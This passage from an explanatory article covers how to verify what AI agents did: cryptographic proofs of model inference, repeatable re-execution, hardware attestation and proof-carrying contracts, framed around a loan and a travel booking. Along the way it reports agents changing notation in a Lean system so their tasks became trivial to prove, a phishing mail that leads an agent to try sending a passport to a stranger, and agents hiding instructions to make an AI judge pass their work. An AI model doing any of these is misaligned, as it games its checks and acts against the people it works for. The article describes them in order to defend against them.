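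Her loan contract also has to act on the result, and 141 megabytes is far too much to send to Ethereum. Liao and colleagues wrap part of their proof in a much smaller one that a contract can check using about 217,000 units of gas. At the gas price the lender paid earlier, this would cost 0.0022 ether, or about $5.40. But the small proof covers only some of the consistency checks, and an auditor has to do the rest off the blockchain, so the contract would rely on the auditor's word. Solberg plans to compress Sable's proofs by proving that the verifier accepted them, but has built only parts of this so far.

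A lender who wants to keep his weights secret has another problem with Sable, because each proof reveals a little about them. Someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out the weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but not the model's architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights.

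The software that checks the proofs can have bugs, as on a rollup. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that FlashProve's protocol is secure, and wrote a slow verifier in the same system. People would normally use a faster verifier written in C++, which has no such guarantee, although the two gave the same result on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same protocol.

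### The model in the proof and the model on the server

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that full proofs cover an integer version of the model that providers don't use. Their servers run models in floating-point arithmetic, where small differences in rounding can change which token ranks highest.

FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the ordinary model on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token of a 200-token reply had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, the two models would write the same reply less than once in a million times. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from the ordinary model matched the integer model's top choice at every token. An honest provider who served the ordinary model couldn't prove those replies.

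The provider can avoid this by serving the integer model itself. Solberg wrote software that does this. It was slightly faster than a common 8-bit version of the same model when serving one user at a time, but with 32 users it produced tokens at 79% of that version's speed. The integer model also loses some quality. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and did 8.3% worse on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Its versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

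Song's objection is therefore strong for a company that already serves millions of people and doesn't want to change its model. It matters less for the lender, who can choose the integer model from the start. The borrower only needs the proof she receives to be about the same version of the model as the tests she relies on.

Song's alternative uses the ordinary model unchanged. The server records its intermediate results, and the prover commits to them and then proves a random sample of the steps, allowing for rounding in each one. If half of the computation is wrong, a random step passes half the time, so 105 random steps all pass with probability 2^-105. Even a provider who tried 2^64 times in private would have less than one chance in two trillion of finding a sample that passed.

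However, the default settings guarantee nothing if less than half the computation or fewer than half the tokens are wrong. These settings may be enough to catch a company that switches to a cheaper model to save money. But the lender only has to change one token, from EXTEND to REFUSE, and Song lists such small changes among the things the system doesn't prevent. A stricter threshold of 10% would require more than six times as many samples and still miss a single changed token in 200.

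Sampling hasn't made the proofs fast yet, either. Song's took about 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied proofs of sampled layers to models as large as a Llama-2 with 70 billion weights, but its result for that model comes from a single run.

### Proving a test score

The same methods can show how a hidden model did on a test. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, propose this order:

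1. The auditor decides how to score the model, and the trainer commits to its weights.
2. The auditor chooses the test questions and sends them to the trainer.
3. The trainer runs the committed model on them and proves the resulting score.

The trainer can't tune the model to the questions, because he sees them only after he has committed to the model. The score can measure accuracy, the gap between the model's results for two groups of people, or how often the model refuses harmful requests. If the borrower's proof of inference uses the same commitment, she also knows that the model with the proven score is the one that answered her.

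For the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model on a 512-token text, proving took 131 seconds and verification took less than half a second. If each of the 3,000 loan requests in the earlier example took that long, proving the score would take four and a half days. These times leave out some work, because Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately and didn't measure one complete proof from input to score.

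The auditor also needs fresh questions for each new version, since the trainer has seen the old ones. The proof doesn't improve the test. If the auditor's questions include no late employers, the borrower learns little from a perfect score about how the model will treat hers.

### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training would show that the weights came from running a stated procedure on a stated dataset. It would prevent a trainer from secretly editing the weights afterwards to add a backdoor. It would also have to show where the random numbers used in training came from, since some backdoors depend on tampering with them. Someone would still have to judge the quality of the data.

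Proving training takes far more computation than proving inference. In each training cycle, the model processes some examples, and the software works out how each weight contributed to the errors and adjusts the weights. Training repeats this cycle many times, and a full proof has to cover every repetition. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes per cycle for VGG-11, an image classifier much smaller than today's language models. At that rate, 100,000 cycles would take almost three years. Another system, which proves that training protected the privacy of the people in the data, took around 100 hours on a standard set of small images.

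## Re-running the model and attesting the hardware

With Sable, proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating it. The borrower has two faster ways to find out whether the lender's model really refused her. Someone else can run the model again on her message and compare the replies, or the lender's server can use a processor that signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded.

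Re-execution works for smart contracts because every honest node gets the same result. Two honest computers running the same language model may not.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Suppose the agent always picks the most probable token, so there is no random draw. Its reply can still change from one run to the next, because computers round as they add. Take a calculator that keeps only three significant digits:

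```
(1000 + 4) + 4  =  1000 + 4  =  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  =  1000 + 8  =  1010
```

In the first line, 1004 rounds down to 1000 twice. In the second, adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1008 rounds up to 1010. GPUs, the processors that run most large models, keep more digits than this, but they do billions of additions for every token.

The order of the additions depends partly on how busy the server is, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each GPU core can calculate whole sums. If the batch is small, the software may split each sum among several cores to keep more of them busy, then add the partial results. The borrower's reply can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at the time.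 Different types of GPU also divide up the work differently.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different replies. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The two continuations must have had almost equal scores, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to change which one the model picked, and the later text depended on that choice.

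The differences can change a model's answers as well as its wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9%, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens, when only the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size changed. If EXTEND and REFUSE were nearly tied, a lender who wanted a refusal could run the request in batches of different sizes until he got REFUSE, even if the random seed were fixed.

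### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by rewriting the relevant GPU routines so that the order of the additions no longer depends on the batch size. Ordinary software might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 one time and two parts of 500 the next. The new routines always use parts of a fixed size, such as 256, and put the remaining 232 terms in a last, smaller part. With these routines, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, soon built on them, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

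These routines don't guarantee that two types of GPU will produce identical outputs. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), mostly by researchers at the company Gensyn, presents a library called RepOps that does. When RepOps multiplies two matrices, it calculates different entries of the result in parallel but adds up the terms of each entry one after another, in the same order on every chip.

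Both methods make the model slower:

| Method | Model | Hardware | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant routines | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | One GPU | 62% |
| RepOps | Llama, 1 billion | A100 GPU, 40 GB | 58% |
| RepOps | Llama, 8 billion | A100 GPU, 80 GB | 98% |
| RepOps | Llama, 1 billion | T4 GPU, 16 GB | 218% |

The first figure comes from software that Thinking Machines Lab had not fully optimised. The RepOps library supported only 32-bit numbers and models that fit on a single GPU. Most providers use 16 bits or fewer to save memory and time, and the RepOps figures don't include the extra memory and time they would need to switch to 32 bits.

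Whole numbers avoid the problem because their sum is the same in any order. A lender who served an integer model like Solberg's could therefore use both exact re-execution and proofs.

### Settling a dispute about a model's reply

Once honest computers all get the same reply from a model, a contract can treat that reply the way an optimistic rollup treats a state root. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system. The lender's server posts the reply on the blockchain with a deposit, and anyone who gets a different reply can use a bisection game to narrow the dispute to one instruction.

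A reply of 200 tokens from a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.8 trillion multiplications and additions, so halving the dispute each round would take about 42 rounds to reach a single operation. Memory is a harder problem, because the simple virtual machine that Conway and colleagues use for disputes can address only about 4 gigabytes, and their 7-billion-weight model takes up 26. They therefore settle disputes in phases. The two sides first run the model at nearly normal speed to find the part of the calculation where they disagree, then load only the data for that part into the virtual machine.

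Arun and colleagues stop earlier, at a single operation such as one matrix product. The client sends the same job to two or more providers and acts as the referee if their answers differ. She compares hashes of their intermediate results, finds the first operation on which they disagree, and checks it in one of three ways:

- If the providers describe different operations, she looks at the published model to see which is right.
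- If they started with different inputs, she traces those inputs back to the committed weights or to an earlier result that both accepted.
- If only their outputs differ, she runs that one operation herself.

This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed for the whole model, so she could do it on a fairly modest computer. It would be harder to do in an Ethereum contract, because Ethereum's virtual machine has no floating-point arithmetic. Conway and colleagues put the gas needed to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of whole numbers at over 3 billion units, far more than fits in a block.

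Two providers running the 8-billion-weight Llama with RepOps would use about four times the computing time of one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimated that producing a cryptographic proof took at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation it proved. Sable and FlashProve have since reduced that to less than 100 times, so re-execution has a much smaller advantage than it had in early 2025. Re-execution also gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, because the client accepts a false answer if every provider lies.

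### What waiting and watching cost

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) gives seven days as the typical challenge period for systems like opML. The borrower asked for her extension on 25 June, so a refusal that day would become final on 2 July, two days after the loan was due. The lender could accept this delay because the borrower's ether is worth 2,500 dollars and she owes 1,500. Its price would have to fall by more than 40% before the delay cost him anything on the loan itself.

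A week is far too long for an agent that trades on current prices, or for any contract that needs the reply before it can continue. The contract could act immediately and let the borrower claim compensation later, but then the lender's deposit has to be large enough to cover the borrower's loss, and the borrower has to go without her ether in the meantime.

A dispute can also take away her privacy. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* points out that the challenger needs the full record of the calculation, including the prompt. Anyone who might want to check the refusal could therefore read her message about her employer.

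Then someone has to do the checking, which costs money even if the lender is honest. A stranger will do it only if:

```
chance of a false reply * reward for exposing it > cost of a check
```

If a check costs 10 cents and catching a false reply earns 1,000 dollars, checking is profitable only when more than one reply in 10,000 is false. If fraud becomes rarer than that, the checkers stop, and the lender can cheat again with little risk. This is called the verifier's dilemma. One solution is to pay checkers a regular fee. Another, which was part of Truebit's original design, is to plant false replies and reward whoever finds them.

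The borrower has $2,500 of ether at stake, so she doesn't need a reward. If the lender has published the weights, she may be able to check the refusal herself, since Conway and colleagues ran their 7-billion-weight model on an ordinary PC with 32 gigabytes of memory and no GPU.

### Checks that tolerate small differences

Most providers don't use repeatable arithmetic, so other researchers have looked for checks that allow for rounding. These checks are fast because a model can process a finished text in one pass but has to write a new one token by token.

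In TOPLOC, the provider records some of the model's internal numbers as it writes. For each token, the last layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama produces 4,096 numbers. Rounding affects the largest ones least, so Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, keep only the top 128, and only once every 32 tokens. A compact encoding stores them in 258 bytes. The verifier runs the finished text through the model, calculates the same 128 numbers and compares them. One of the tests counts how many differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, and rejects the reply if there are more than 38:

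| What the provider ran | Numbers that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model, on other chips or with other software | At most 28 |
| The right model, with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed substitutions in their tests, but warn that small changes to the prompt, light further training and the use of 8-bit numbers to save money are much harder to detect. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) likewise found that TOPLOC's fixed limits don't reliably catch less precise versions of a model.

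A more serious weakness for the borrower is that TOPLOC shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could make up any text, run the right model over it and submit perfect records. The lender could therefore type REFUSE himself, run the model over it and still pass TOPLOC's check.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by checking the random draw. Many servers draw a token by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total. With the right kind of random numbers, this gives the same odds as drawing from the probabilities. Suppose the model again gives EXTEND a score of 2.00 and REFUSE 1.15, and the agreed seed produces the random numbers 0.30 and 0.50:

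```
EXTEND:  2.00 + 0.30 = 2.30
REFUSE:  1.15 + 0.50 = 1.65
```

The agent should answer EXTEND. If the lender reports REFUSE, the verifier finds that REFUSE's total is 0.65 below EXTEND's. If rounding can move each total by at most 0.02, it can't explain a gap of more than 0.04, so the lender must have done something else. About one seed in 60 would leave the two totals within 0.04 of each other, and the lender could then report either answer without being caught.

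In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on three models, more than 98% of the provider's tokens matched the verifier's exactly. With false alarms limited to 1%, they could tell a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Detecting smaller changes took thousands of tokens. When the provider and verifier used different GPUs, the standard version of the test missed some of the smallest changes to one model, such as a slight increase in randomness.

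These results are averages over many tokens, so they can miss a single changed word, as Song's sampling can. The borrower's checker should therefore look at the decision itself. Long replies are also risky. If a 200-token explanation contains four near ties, the lender can choose between two tokens at each, which gives him 16 versions to pick from. This is almost as useful to him as trying different seeds. Having the agent give its decision before its explanation is safer.

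A verifier doesn't have to check every reply. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a model with the help of strangers' computers, uses TOPLOC to check random samples that providers don't know in advance, and penalises those who fail. If the lender gained 500 dollars from each false refusal and a checker examined one decision in 20, a penalty of more than 9,500 dollars would make cheating unprofitable on average.

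TOPLOC and Token-DiFR require the verifier to have the model's weights. A lender who keeps his model secret could let an auditor run these checks, but the borrower would then have to trust the auditor.

### How a processor vouches for its software

Attestation lets the lender keep the weights to himself, and nobody has to run the model twice. It relies on a processor that contains a secret key and on a certificate from the processor's maker for the matching public key. The borrower's request would go through these steps:

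1. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The combined hash is called the measurement.
2. The loaded software creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement, the new public key and a random number from the borrower, which prevents the lender from reusing an old statement.
4. Her device checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash of a published build.
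5. If they match, her device encrypts her message so that only the measured software can read it. The software signs its reply with the private key.

The processor encrypts protected memory, so the server's owner shouldn't be able to read her message or change the program while it runs. This is called confidential computing.

The measurement is a hash, so she still needs source code that compiles to the same build. This is the same as source verification, except that she checks the build against the processor's statement instead of the bytecode on the blockchain. The measured software must also hash the weights when it loads them, or the lender could run an approved program with a different model.

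Attestation can cover more of the agent than a proof of inference can. If the harness is part of the measured software, one signature can cover the prompt, the seed, the price lookup, the reply and the transaction the agent sends. But the measurement describes the software only as it was when it loaded. If an attacker later uses a bug to take control of the harness, the processor will still report the original measurement.

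### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Before sending a request, the phone gets attestations from the servers that might handle it. The phone then encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements appear in a public log of Apple's software releases, so a server running unlisted software can't read the request.

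The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but can't remove or alter old ones without leaving evidence. To run special software that spies on one user, Apple would have to list that software publicly. The request also passes through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address and makes it harder to steer a particular person to a particular server.

Apple also publishes the software images so that researchers can inspect what the servers run. It offers tools for running the server software on a Mac and rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. But it has released source code for only some components, so researchers have to study the rest as compiled programs, like a borrower reading a contract's bytecode. Apple can take up to 90 days to publish an image after listing it, so a phone may rely on server software that nobody outside the company has examined.

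Users still have to trust Apple a great deal, because it designs the processors, writes the server software, and makes the phone that does the checking. The log mainly prevents Apple from secretly treating one person differently. Apple built the system to protect users' data, so a lender who wanted to convince a borrower, or a contract, that a certain model had refused her would also need signed replies like those in the steps above.

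### The cost on Nvidia's GPUs

A large model needs GPUs as well as an ordinary processor, so both must be protected and attest to the software they run. Nvidia added a mode for this to the H100, a GPU it announced in 2022. Phala Network, a company that sells access to protected hardware, tested the H100 with partners in 2024 and found that the mode slowed most typical requests by less than 7%. The slowdown came mostly from encrypting data sent to and from the GPU, not from the model's calculations, so it was close to zero for the largest models and longest texts. Nvidia says its later Blackwell GPUs run at almost the same speed with protection as without it.

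Even a 7% slowdown is tiny compared with the cost of a proof, and the borrower gets her answer immediately.

### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025 three groups of researchers published attacks on the protected memory of servers with Intel and AMD processors. In each case, they placed a small device between the processor and its memory. An attack published in January 2026 needed no such device:

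| Attack | What it showed | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham) | A device costing about $50 could get around the protection on Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory | Physical access to the server |
| WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) | An attacker could extract the key that an Intel processor uses for attestation | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 |
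| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix) | The same kind of attack worked on newer memory and on AMD processors, and the stolen keys could also undermine Nvidia's protected GPUs | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 |
| StackWarp (the CISPA research centre, 2026) | A malicious operator could interfere with programs inside AMD's protected virtual machines | Control of the server's software |

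In response to the 2025 attacks, Intel and AMD said their products aren't designed to withstand physical tampering with the server. AMD issued a fix for the flaw behind StackWarp.

The makers' reply is reasonable for a cloud company with guards, cameras and a reputation to protect. It doesn't help the borrower if the server is in the lender's office, because the lender has the physical access he needs and a reason to use it. If he extracts an attestation key, he can sign a statement that an honest agent is running and then write the refusals himself. The borrower's device would accept the statement because the signature would be genuine. The maker can cancel a stolen key, but only once it knows about the theft.

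She would be safer if the lender had to rent the server from a large data centre with no interest in her loan. But an ordinary attestation identifies the processor that signed it, not the processor's location, so she would need separate evidence that the server is in such a data centre.

### Which method suits the loan

Xia and colleagues argue that agents that act alone with a lot at stake need strong cryptographic guarantees, while a deposit or a good reputation may be enough for less risky ones. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* proposes combining two of the methods, protected hardware and the optimistic approach.

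For the borrower's loan, the lender could run an integer model on an attested server, which would give her a signed reply at once. He could also put down a deposit that he would lose if she asked for a cryptographic proof of the reply and he couldn't produce one. The proof would cost a few cents, and he would pay for it only when she disputed a refusal. A stolen attestation key wouldn't help him then, because he couldn't prove a reply that the committed model hadn't given.

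| | Cryptographic proof | Re-execution | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | About 40 to 90 times the cost of the reply | At least one more run for a full repeat, and up to about twice the time per run on A100 GPUs for repeatable arithmetic | Under 7% for most requests on an H100 |
| Delay | About a minute and a half for a short exchange with Sable | One run if the borrower checks it herself, or about seven days if a contract waits for challenges | Almost none |
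| Secrecy of the weights | FlashProve hides them, but Sable's proofs gradually reveal them | Whoever checks needs them | The lender can keep them secret |
| Who must be trusted | The authors of the proof software, and the mathematics behind it | At least one honest person who can afford to check | The processor's maker, and everyone with physical access to the server |

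## Readable rules around an unreadable model

Proofs, re-execution and attested hardware can show the borrower that the lender's model really refused her, but she still can't tell beforehand what the model will do. The lender could instead leave the model unexamined and limit its effects with a short program that the borrower can read. The model proposes an action, and the program decides whether it takes effect.

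### An account with limits

Suppose the lender's agent now runs his whole business, paying out new loans from a fund of 30,000 tokens and answering requests for more time. He keeps the fund in a smart contract that accepts only certain calls from the agent's key:

```
function pay(loan, amount):          // agent only
    require today <= 31 December
    require loan is on approved_list
    require paid_today + amount <= 3000
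    paid_today = paid_today + amount
    send amount to loan
function refuse(loan):               // agent only
    require price_of_ether() < 1.6 * loan.debt
    loan.refused = true
```

(The sketch omits the line that resets `paid_today` at midnight.) A borrower who asks for ten more days gets them once, unless the agent has called `refuse`.

If someone tricks this agent the way a player tricked Freysa, it may try to send the fund to a stranger, but the contract will reject the payment because the stranger isn't on the list. If one of the approved loan contracts has a bug, the agent can lose 3,000 tokens a day through it. A lender who checks every morning could lose two days' allowance, or 6,000 tokens, between checks.

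The borrower owes 1,500 tokens, so the agent can't refuse her unless ether is below 2,400 dollars. Below 2,250, the contract can liquidate her position anyway. The model's assessment of her employer therefore matters only between those two prices, and she can work this out without knowing the model's weights.

Within that range, the agent can obey the rules and still refuse her for a foolish reason or because of her surname, or lend the full daily allowance just before ether crashes.

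It also matters which decision requires a call. If the agent had to call `extend` to give her more time, it could harm her by doing nothing, and a `require` line can't prevent that. As with any contract, she should also check whether an admin key can change the 1.6.

### A proof for every action

Fixed limits also block harmless actions. Suppose a family wants to spend at most 2,000 euros on three nights in hotels. A cap of 600 euros a night keeps the total to 1,800, but it rules out one night at 900 followed by two at 500, which total only 1,900. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) use this example in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* to argue for a different arrangement, which they call PC2. The contract states what must remain true, and before each action the agent has to prove that the action will keep it true.

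The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof of its safety that a computer can check. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by one of Necula's former students, explains why checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Each step of a formal proof applies a rule from a fixed list, so the checker only has to go through the steps in order.

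In *Proof-Carrying Smart Contracts*, Dickerson, Gazzillo and colleagues applied this to upgrades. Developers could replace a contract's code only with code that provably met the same specification. If the specification set the borrower's threshold at 150%, no upgrade could raise it to 170%.

PC2 asks for a proof of each thing an AI agent does. In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent, which the family can't inspect, to arrange a three-night trip:

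| Part of the contract | Its purpose | In the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | Conditions that must hold at every instant | Commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. Send the passport only to the consulate. Book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. |
| Expert | Answers questions that no formula can | A fixed model and prompt that rate hotels from photos and reviews |
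| Tools | The agent's only ways to act | Rate a hotel, book it, download mail, send the passport, claim payment |
| Goal | Releases the payment once the agent proves it | Confirmed bookings for all three nights, and a granted visa |
| Escrow | Payment held until the contract ends | 300 euros, separate from the travel budget |
| Termination | Ends the contract if the goal isn't met | A refund if the visa is refused or 30 days pass |

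The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock, a sealed environment that holds the escrow and the passport and carries out the agent's calls. The Airlock's software is open, and both sides use attestation to check that the machine has loaded it.

### One call accepted, one refused

For each call, the Airlock writes the statement that the agent must prove. In simplified form, it is:

```
the tool's description covers this call, and
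in every state the call could lead to:
    committed spending is at most 2000, and
    only the consulate has received the passport, and
    every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7
```

The agent wants to book Hotel Aurora for the first night, for up to 900 euros. The family hasn't committed any money yet, so spending stays at zero if the call fails and rises to at most 900 euros if it succeeds. Both amounts are within the budget. The expert's rating of 8 is high enough, and booking doesn't send the passport anywhere. The agent writes this argument as a proof in Lean, the Airlock checks it, and the booking goes through.

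Later the agent downloads its mail. In one message, someone claiming to be from the visa office asks for the passport to be sent to x@visa.io. The agent believes it and tries to send the passport there. But the call could give x@visa.io the passport, so the statement is false and the agent can't prove it. The Airlock refuses the call and returns an error message.

The expert gives Hotel Belvedere a 5, so the agent can't book it, and asking again returns the same recorded 5. This doesn't require the Airlock to detect that the message is a trick or to have a record of the commission Belvedere pays the agency.

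The first line of the statement prevents the agent from getting approval for a call whose effects nobody has described. Without that line, if a tool's description listed no outcomes for some unusual call, the call would count as safe because it had no unsafe outcomes listed.

The agent must not write the statement it has to prove either. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents using a Lean submission system changed the notation so that their task became trivial to prove.

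Conditions can change while the agent is looking for a proof. The Airlock therefore runs a control routine between calls, and each proof must remain valid for a stated number of these steps. If more steps pass, the agent needs a new proof.

The control routine also has to act early enough to allow for the time until its next check and the time a shutdown takes. Suppose an agent may spend 100 euros on cloud computers that cost up to 2 euros a minute and take 5 minutes to shut down. If the routine runs every 3 minutes, it must start the shutdown once the bill passes 84 euros, because waiting for the next check and then shutting down would take 8 minutes and could cost another 16 euros.

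None of the three travel clauses really needs a proof. A single `require` line could test the statement about spending by checking that the amount already committed plus the new amount is at most 2,000. Proofs are more useful when nobody has worked out the right test, or when no program could decide every case.

Ciliberto and colleagues show that any safe rule using the same information would allow a call only if the required statement is true. In principle, then, PC2 never blocks a call that such a rule would allow, though the agent may fail to find the proof in time.

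### What the theorems promise

The main theorem is that the clauses hold at every instant from the contract's start to its end, even in the middle of a call, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. Another theorem is that the contract can end in only three ways: it never starts, it pays out from a state in which the goal was true, or it terminates for one of the agreed reasons. If the contract has a deadline, the payment or the termination procedure begins by then.

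These results concern the Airlock's records. Another theorem extends them to the real money and passport, for any agent, including a malicious one. There is also a proof that developers can verify tools separately and combine them, as long as no tool causes changes that another tool's description rules out. No theorem guarantees that the family will get its trip. If the agent can't find any proofs, it books nothing, and the family gets its 300 euros back.

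The authors have published definitions and proofs in Lean, which checks that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Whether the assumptions are true is a separate matter:

| Assumption | Who could support it |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | The checker's developers |
| Each tool's description covers everything a call can do | The tool's developers and the services it uses |
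| The control routine can start the contract safely and keep it within its clauses | Whoever designed the contract |
| The Airlock runs as designed, so nobody can swap the hotel after the check | The Airlock's host and the processor's maker |
| The Airlock's records match the world | The hotels, the payment provider and the tools' developers |
| The clauses cover what the family wants to protect | The family and the agency |
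| The agent has no way to act outside the Airlock | The Airlock's provider |

The first assumption is probably the safest. Lean (2026) has a small core program that checks proofs, and other developers have written independent versions in different programming languages. When two versions disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. If the Airlock requires several versions to accept a proof, a false statement passes only if all of them are wrong.

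Matching the records to actual spending takes more care. If the Airlock recorded spending only when a receipt arrived, the agent could commit 1,200 euros to one hotel and another 1,200 to a second before the first receipt came. Both calls would appear to fit the budget, and the family would owe 2,400 euros. The paper's payment tool therefore records the full amount before it sends the payment instruction, so the second call fails. This works only if the payment provider never charges more than the instruction allows.

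Bookings depend even more on outsiders. A digital signature can show that a confirmation came from the booking service, but the hotel may still give the room to someone else. This is the oracle problem again, and proofs inside the Airlock can't solve it.

Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host an Airlock, since the parties check what code runs, not who runs it. This is too optimistic, given the physical attacks on attested processors. For example, a family would be unwise to let the travel agency host the machine that protects its passport details.

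The paper reports no deployment and no performance test. Its travel session is an illustration with sketched proofs. The measures it proposes for a trial include how often agents find proofs in time, how much useful work they finish, and the total cost. The trial would also count rejected calls, so that a system can't score well by refusing everything.

They also explain why PC2 isn't a smart contract. A smart contract governs what happens on a blockchain, while PC2 governs payments, bookings and documents in the world, and can use a blockchain as one way to pay. The guarantee also differs, because every Ethereum node re-runs a smart contract, but a single machine runs the Airlock. Both parties can read the Airlock's log of accepted calls and proofs, but if the host switches the machine off, nothing else will carry out the refund.

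### Clauses that need a judge

A formula can easily check whether a hotel's score is at least 7 out of 10, but it can't work out that score from photos and reviews. PC2 therefore lets the parties name an expert when they sign, and the expert's answer counts as true for the purposes of the contract. The log can show that the agreed model gave Hotel Aurora an 8, but not that the family will like the hotel.

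*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for markets in which AI agents hire each other. An "AI judge" checks the finished work against the contract's terms and returns pass or fail, and a smart contract pays or withholds payment accordingly. The paper also suggests that agents put down a deposit before taking on risky tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds them malicious or negligent.

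The judge has a harder job than PC2's expert, because it assesses the whole result instead of one narrow question along the way. It also reads evidence written by the party who wants to be paid. An agent writing a report for a client can fill it with whatever tends to impress the judge, or hide instructions in it telling the judge to pass the report. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger in a footnote and call for independent bodies to provide the judges, strict performance assessments, and protection against manipulation, but they don't describe a working judge that meets these conditions.

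Hotels can also tailor their evidence to the expert. The model and prompt are fixed, so if Belvedere has a copy, it can test descriptions in private, as a borrower could with the lender's public model, and publish one that gets a 7. If the contract treats the new description as new evidence and allows a new rating, the recorded 5 no longer protects the family. Limiting the number of ratings doesn't help much, because the private tests don't count towards the limit.

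Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the expert on borderline and deliberately misleading examples, specifying which evidence it sees, and stating when new evidence justifies another look. Specifying the evidence is likely to help most. If the expert reads only reviews by guests with confirmed stays, Belvedere can't sway it by rewriting its own description, although it could still pay guests to write favourable reviews.

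The other clauses also limit the harm to the family if the expert is deceived. A bad hotel with a rating of 7 still can't take more than the budget or obtain the passport.

### What a registry entry proves

Before hiring the agency's agent, the family might look it up in a registry. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for Ethereum in 2025, defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry collects feedback from clients, and the validation registry records the results of outside checks, such as re-running the agent's work or verifying a cryptographic proof.

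The entries show who registered what, but a false description of an agent is just as easy to register as a true one. An owner can open a hundred accounts and use them to praise his own agent. Even honest feedback may describe a model the owner has since replaced.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) addresses model replacement by adding a hash of the agent's architecture and weights to its registration, so that changing either cancels the agent's certificate. The owner could still register one model and run another, unless a proof or an attestation tied each action to that hash.

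Baxi would also set each agent's budget according to its worst result on three tests he designed. He proves that the penalties an agent could owe never exceed its budget ceiling, but this follows from the ceiling itself and would be true even if the tests measured nothing.

Tomašev and colleagues want each agent's identity tied to a verified legal owner. The family would then know whom to sue, though the agent would be no more reliable.

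### A contract that asks for the wrong thing

The travel contract's goal requires a granted visa and a booked hotel for each of three nights, but none of the contract's formulas requires the hotels to be in the same city. The agent could book the first night in Lisbon, the second in Oslo and the third in Athens. If each hotel had a rating of at least 7 and the total were within 2,000 euros, every call would have a valid proof and the agency would collect its 300 euros.

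Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare giving an AI system an objective to writing a contract, and argue that neither can include everything people care about. Better enforcement can't repair such an omission and may make things worse, because an AI agent booking a family's trip as cheaply as the clauses allow is likely to find the places where they differ from what the family meant. A human travel agent would know without being told that the hotels should be near each other.

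Ciliberto and colleagues accept this objection. They give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) makes a related proposal with the same gap. It proposes that AI systems attach proofs to answers such as tax calculations, but it leaves out of scope whether the specification is correct and whether the inputs are genuine.

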